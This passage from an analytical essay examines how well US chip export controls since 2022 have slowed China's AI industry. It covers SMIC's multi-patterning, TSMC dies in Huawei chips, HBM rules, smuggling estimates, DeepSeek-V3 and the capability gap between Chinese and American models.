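SMIC got around this by repeated patterning. In one version, the factory prints widely spaced ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the ridges. The film stays behind, so each ridge leaves two lines. Doing this again gives four. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a later SMIC chip and examined it under an electron microscope to reconstruct the steps used to make it. They concluded that SMIC had printed lines 128 nanometres apart and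 turned them into fins 32 nanometres apart. Each extra round takes more machine time and adds chances for error, so the factory makes fewer chips and throws more of them away.

Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the controls had failed. By one official standard the controls had failed, since Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had said they would shut down China's advanced production. But SMIC had been selling 7-nanometre chips since July 2022 at the latest, before the controls began, so the phone did not show that it had advanced a generation under them. In a December 2024 report for CSIS, Allen put more weight on volume, writing that SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands.

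### The TSMC dies

The factory ban also failed to keep TSMC-made chips out of Huawei's products. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip and found that TSMC had made the processor die, four years after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In early November the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips used in AI.

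The foreign direct product rule depends on the manufacturer knowing whose chip it is making and what the chip is for. A front company can lie about both, but it cannot hide the size of the die. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each of the two processor dies in Huawei's next chip, the 910C, measures about 665 square millimetres, nearly five times the area of a recent Huawei phone processor. Few products other than data centre chips need that much silicon. In January 2025 BIS told manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip was over the AI limits unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouched for it.

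By then Huawei had a large stock. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Much of the hardware in Huawei's chips came from Taiwan and South Korea, though Nvidia had complained that the controls were creating a Chinese competitor.

### December 2024: memory, names and a longer reach

BIS's next major revision, on 2 December 2024, targeted that imported memory. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and with ordinary memory the processor would spend much of its time waiting. Manufacturers therefore stack memory dies and place the stacks beside the processor. Every leading AI chip uses this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS cited an estimate that HBM makes up about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

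SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominated the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei bought mostly from Samsung, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule had stopped those purchases. HBM is useful to control because a company can't finish a competitive AI chip without it, however many processor dies it has.

BIS defined the limit by memory bandwidth density, which is the memory's speed in gigabytes per second divided by the area of its package or stack in square millimetres. Sales to China of memory above 3.3 face a presumption of denial. A stack covering 100 square millimetres, for example, reaches the limit at 330 gigabytes per second. According to Allen's report, the limit allows HBM2, a type introduced in 2016, and blocks every later generation. Sellers of HBM2 must still deal directly with the final user, who may not put it in an AI chip. The foreign direct product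 rule extends these restrictions to the Korean companies because they use American tools.

BIS exempted memory already fixed to a processor and applied its chip limits instead. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20 with HBM3, a type of memory that Huawei could no longer legally buy for its own chips.

BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. Allen thought the listings partly made up for the allies' lack of controls on components. He also thought they helped Dutch and Japanese licensing officials, who have fewer staff and could now check a list instead of investigating how a buyer would use a machine.

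The most aggressive change was to the foreign direct product rule. Until then, BIS had mostly used the rule in the chip industry to control chips made on American machines. The new version covered advanced chipmaking tools if they contained even one chip made on American machines. Nearly every modern tool contains one, including tools built in China from Chinese chips. BIS had little hope of making Chinese companies comply, but it could now stop an American toolmaker from supplying China through a plant in Malaysia.

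The rule exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, and BIS listed 33 exempt countries, including Japan and most of the European Union. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. The exemption rewarded allies for adopting the American limits. The Netherlands announced new controls on equipment for making HBM, to take effect in April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*.

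### Too late, or too much?

Allen approved of the rule's direction but complained about its timing. Reuters had reported in late July 2024 that HBM controls were coming, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, four months before the rule. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had reportedly begun buying equipment to make its own HBM that February. In his report for CSIS, Allen concluded that the United States updated its controls only once a year while Chinese buyers reacted within weeks, and that simple rules issued quickly would work better than complex ones issued late.

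Allen also thought BIS had left large gaps. It had not put CXMT on the Entity List, although CXMT was one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM. CXMT was also a huge customer, whose reported output rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, and according to an unconfirmed press report, Japan had argued forcefully against listing it. BIS did list the other company, Huawei's partner XMC, but gave it a new exception for buying tools to make older chips. Allen expected XMC to buy those tools and later use them for HBM. Even so, he judged that the controls had held SMIC back and that their greatest effect was still to come.

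Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned in 2023 that US export controls risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". Critics similarly argue that controls on chipmaking tools push China to remove American technology from its factories. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* responds that China had already decided to do so. An official Chinese roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic products to replace most imports in key industries by 2025.

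That answer is good on the Chinese government's intentions but weaker on Chinese factories. Factory managers had little reason to accept an inferior local machine while they could buy the American one, regardless of the roadmap. The controls gave them a reason, and so gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Allen had accepted this argument for chips in 2022, and it applies to tools as well. The controls on parts were supposed to prevent Chinese toolmakers from replacing American suppliers, but US allies had not matched those controls.

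Allied governments and companies objected to bearing the cost of an American policy. ASML threatened in early 2024 to move out of the Netherlands. According to Triolo (2024), the events of late 2022 dragged allies, including South Korea, into American attempts to restrict China's chip industry. Allen noted that South Korea might prefer to remain subject to the American rule. Adopting its own controls would earn it an exemption, but China might retaliate.

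### What China can make now

SMIC has kept improving its manufacturing processes without EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified SMIC's newest process, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and classed it as a refinement of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, TechInsights also found that N+3 still falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5-nanometre processes.

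In a 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that is several generations old. Huawei's fastest core on the chip draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work on one watt. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better designs. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. It expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade.

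SMIC's capacity has grown too. In what it called a conservative forecast, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It no longer expected SMIC to be the bottleneck for Ascend chips. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. That figure covers everything SMIC makes, so it is weak evidence about AI processors.

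Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's 2026 production equals about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total for that year.

The main constraint is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that in 2026, half of Huawei's chips (750,000) use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and only about 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Because of the shortage, the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026, has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei also shrank its processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are defective.

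In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

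## Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

China's computing power includes foreign chips that its companies import, smuggle or rent abroad, so Huawei's small output alone does not show how much China has. People often merge three questions about the controls: whether China ended up with less compute, whether its models fell further behind, and whether the ban made its chip industry grow faster. The controls could have greatly reduced China's compute without setting back its models much, and rapid growth in its chip industry would not prove that the ban caused it.

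### How much compute China has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H20 counts as about 0.15. The unit leaves out memory, so it undervalues the H20.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply from every source he could find, through about the end of 2025. He was 90 percent confident in the ranges shown here.

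| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal imports include a stockpile from before the rules tightened. Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the one year when they could buy those chips freely. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s, but these are so slow that their combined computing power equals that of only 224,000 H100s. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the total from Chinese suppliers, partly by using the processor dies it had obtained from TSMC.

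Zakaria trusted his total only to within an order of magnitude. His colleague Nick Corvino, who had not seen it, estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk, but warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

China could use roughly 14 percent of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at around 5 million. Customs records show a similar distribution. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

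There is some evidence that China would have had more compute without the controls. In November 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China and the other newly restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of the company's data centre revenue. A share of revenue is not the same as a share of compute, but a fall from around a fifth to a tenth is large. In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen (2025) went further, saying that without the ban the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. As things stand, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one.

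Rented computing is the largest item in Zakaria's table and the least certain, because no cloud company would tell him how much it rents to Chinese customers. He thought delays over long distances would keep Chinese developers from training large models on rented chips, but this is doubtful because chips exchange results during training mainly with each other, inside one data centre. If delays did not prevent this training, renting weakened the controls more than smuggling did. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

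### Smuggling and enforcement

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. No count existed, so CNAS collected press reports, assigned a range to each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, but estimates range from 1 to 40 percent.

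Later evidence raised the estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Known cases come to nearly 300,000, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, the cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

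To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of it becomes known. It chose about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. Trade figures provide an independent hint that the amounts are large. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

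Small deliveries can matter too. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a frontier model, but the controls were originally meant to keep such chips from the military altogether.

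Allen warned in his 2022 CSIS report that BIS's task had become far harder and that most of its new money was for unrelated work. According to CNAS, BIS's enforcement budget then shrank after adjusting for inflation. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million to enforce export controls for a year. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise openly. CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that would let owners prove a chip was outside China.

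### Did a fixed limit bite harder each year?

Allen predicted that a fixed limit would leave China further and further behind. A year later, CNAS (2023) made the same prediction and added that the growing number of restricted chips worldwide would create more opportunities to divert them.

Nvidia's specifications can be used to test this. The B300, for example, performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. The last column compares each chip with the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy without a licence from late 2023 to April 2025.

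| Chip | Year | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | Multiple of the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2 |
| H100 | 2022 | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 7 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 36,000 | 7.5 | 15 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 54,000 | 11 | 23 |
| Rubin | 2026 | about 140,000 | 29 | 59 |

Allen was right about the technology. Nvidia's best chip went from just over the limit to 29 times the limit in six years. The B300's gain over the B200 comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them, but the trend is clear even without that gain.

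His prediction was less accurate about the government and the buyers. In the first year the limit on computing speed hardly mattered, because Chinese companies could buy the H800. In 2026 BIS began to consider sales of the H200 too. The limit never applied to chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad or buy from smugglers, who were offering B200s within months of their release. The prediction was more accurate about Chinese chips. Huawei's newest Ascend has about half the speed of an H100 on 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

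### DeepSeek-V3 and its 2,048 chips

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model for about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, or about 2.79 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, a small sum for a model that could compete with leading American ones.

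The sum covers only the model's final training. DeepSeek said in the same report that it had left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also omits salaries and the price of the hardware. At $25,000 each, the bottom of the range Allen gave the Senate for leading AI chips, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

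V3 was efficient, however. It contains 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Different chips hold different groups of parameters, so tokens have to travel between chips, and the H800's slow links would normally delay them. To limit the delay, DeepSeek sent each token to no more than four servers and set aside part of every chip to handle traffic while the rest kept calculating. It also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

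In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model trained to reason at length, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had used chips that the United States sold legally until it tightened the controls in 2023. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

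The supporters have the stronger argument. V3 is good evidence that the link limit of 2022 was a mistake, but it is weak evidence about the 2023 rule, which came too late to affect the hardware. Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of an American policy that his own government was calling a failure. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. Epoch AI's data are consistent with this, since V3 took about a sixth of the computation of OpenAI's GPT-4 but came out 21 months later.

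The slow links probably pushed DeepSeek towards some of its inventions. But DeepSeek published them, so American companies with many more chips could adopt them too.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of model capability. On this index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

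CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which is a reason for caution, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

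Most of the disagreement comes from people using different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores can't differ by much.

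This also explains how others could report near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap in Stanford University's AI Index as 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A few percentage points can represent many months of progress, so these figures do not contradict CAISI's.

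The trend in late 2026 is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the lag could reach nine months. At most, one can say that Chinese models are four to nine months behind and that the gap has not clearly widened since the controls began.

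China is only months behind the United States in AI, with a seventh of the compute, because following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can read published methods and use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also need much less compute to train one good model than to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. Allen told the Senate that Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud unit, had said in 2025 that the chip shortage was the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip shortage could explain that difference, but so could weaker demand and lower prices.

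### Lost sales and a protected market

Critics such as Reinsch warned from the start that lost export revenue would hurt American innovation. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said that broad and sometimes unilateral restrictions would make the industry less competitive and provoke Chinese retaliation.

The controls hurt American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper by the economists Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, examines suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers lost $130 billion of market value in total, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell. They also cut ties with Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover. In April 2025, after the US government suddenly required a licence to export the H20 chip to China, Nvidia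 warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge.

The feared cut in research did not happen at Nvidia, the company with the most to lose. Between its financial years 2023 and 2025, its revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion and its research spending from $7 billion to $13 billion. Even its sales to China roughly tripled. CNAS (2026) says that manufacturers can no longer make enough AI chips to meet demand. Nvidia can therefore sell the chips it can't sell to China to other customers, so the ban costs it less than the value of the lost Chinese orders.

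The argument about a protected market concerns the longer term. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2023 that if China could not buy American chips, it would build its own. Chinese chips are now the largest source of compute inside China, and Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon have customers that Nvidia might otherwise have kept.

Supporters reply that China had already chosen self-reliance in its 2015 roadmap. As further evidence, Allen testified that the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its factories in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on this full time. He added that China came to dominate solar cells and grew strong in electric cars, although the United States did not restrict its access to either technology.

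The YMTC case supports Allen's argument less than it appears to. The company acted because it feared future controls after the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018. The drive for self-reliance is therefore older than the 2022 rules, but earlier American controls had already strengthened it. Allen acknowledges this, and distinguishes the desire to replace foreign technology from the ability to do so.

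Allen cites a September 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which found China ahead of its 2015 targets in chip design and manufacturing but likely to miss those for equipment and materials. He infers that progress depends on how difficult a technology is, not on how strictly the United States controls it. But the United States controlled some of the most difficult technologies, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the controls from the effect of difficulty.

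IFP, an American think tank, disputes the argument that the controls help Huawei by giving it a protected market. It argues that the Chinese government can create customers for Huawei whatever the United States does, for instance by keeping American chips out of important infrastructure. China did restrict imports of one American chip, the H20, after the United States allowed its sale to China again in July 2025, according to Epoch AI.

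### Retaliation and the race

China responded with export controls of its own. From August 2023 it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and infrared equipment. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS's third major rule, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths in October 2025, amid a wider fight over tariffs and just after BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. Within weeks both governments suspended these measures for a year. The United States had in effect traded an export control for access to minerals, so the critics were right to take retaliation seriously.

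Other critics worried about the effect on AI safety. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody can win an AI arms race between the US and China, and that the two countries should work together on the risks. If Chinese leaders believe Washington wants to hold them back in a decisive technology, they have a reason to spend more on it and to distrust American proposals for restraint. American companies can then cite China's progress as a reason not to slow down.

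Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI was limited. The two governments held official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Amodei has argued that the controls can help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can develop AI more carefully. That only works if the leading country uses its lead to be careful, and American companies also race each other. Allen expected five of them to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026 without any direction from the government. Competition on that scale would probably have continued without the chip rules.

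### What would have happened without the controls?

It is hard to measure how much the controls slowed Chinese AI because nobody can observe how it would have developed if China had been free to buy any chip after 2022. The rules covered the whole country at once, so there is no similar group of exempt Chinese AI companies to use for comparison. A simple before-and-after comparison is also unreliable, because ChatGPT appeared weeks after the first rule and transformed demand for chips everywhere, and Chinese companies had begun stockpiling before the rules came in.

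The better studies, such as KIEP's on Chinese regions and the one by Crosignani and his colleagues on American suppliers, make smaller-scale comparisons. They can show that the controls changed who traded with whom, but not how good DeepSeek's models would have been with 100,000 H100s, because a model's quality depends on many things besides the trade these studies measure.

For AI itself, analysts instead estimate how much compute a specific policy change would add. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This is strong evidence that the controls withhold a lot of compute from China. Estimating how many months of progress the extra chips would bring requires a further assumption about how much Chinese developers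 could do with them. The small gap between American and Chinese models suggests that the effect on any single model might be modest.
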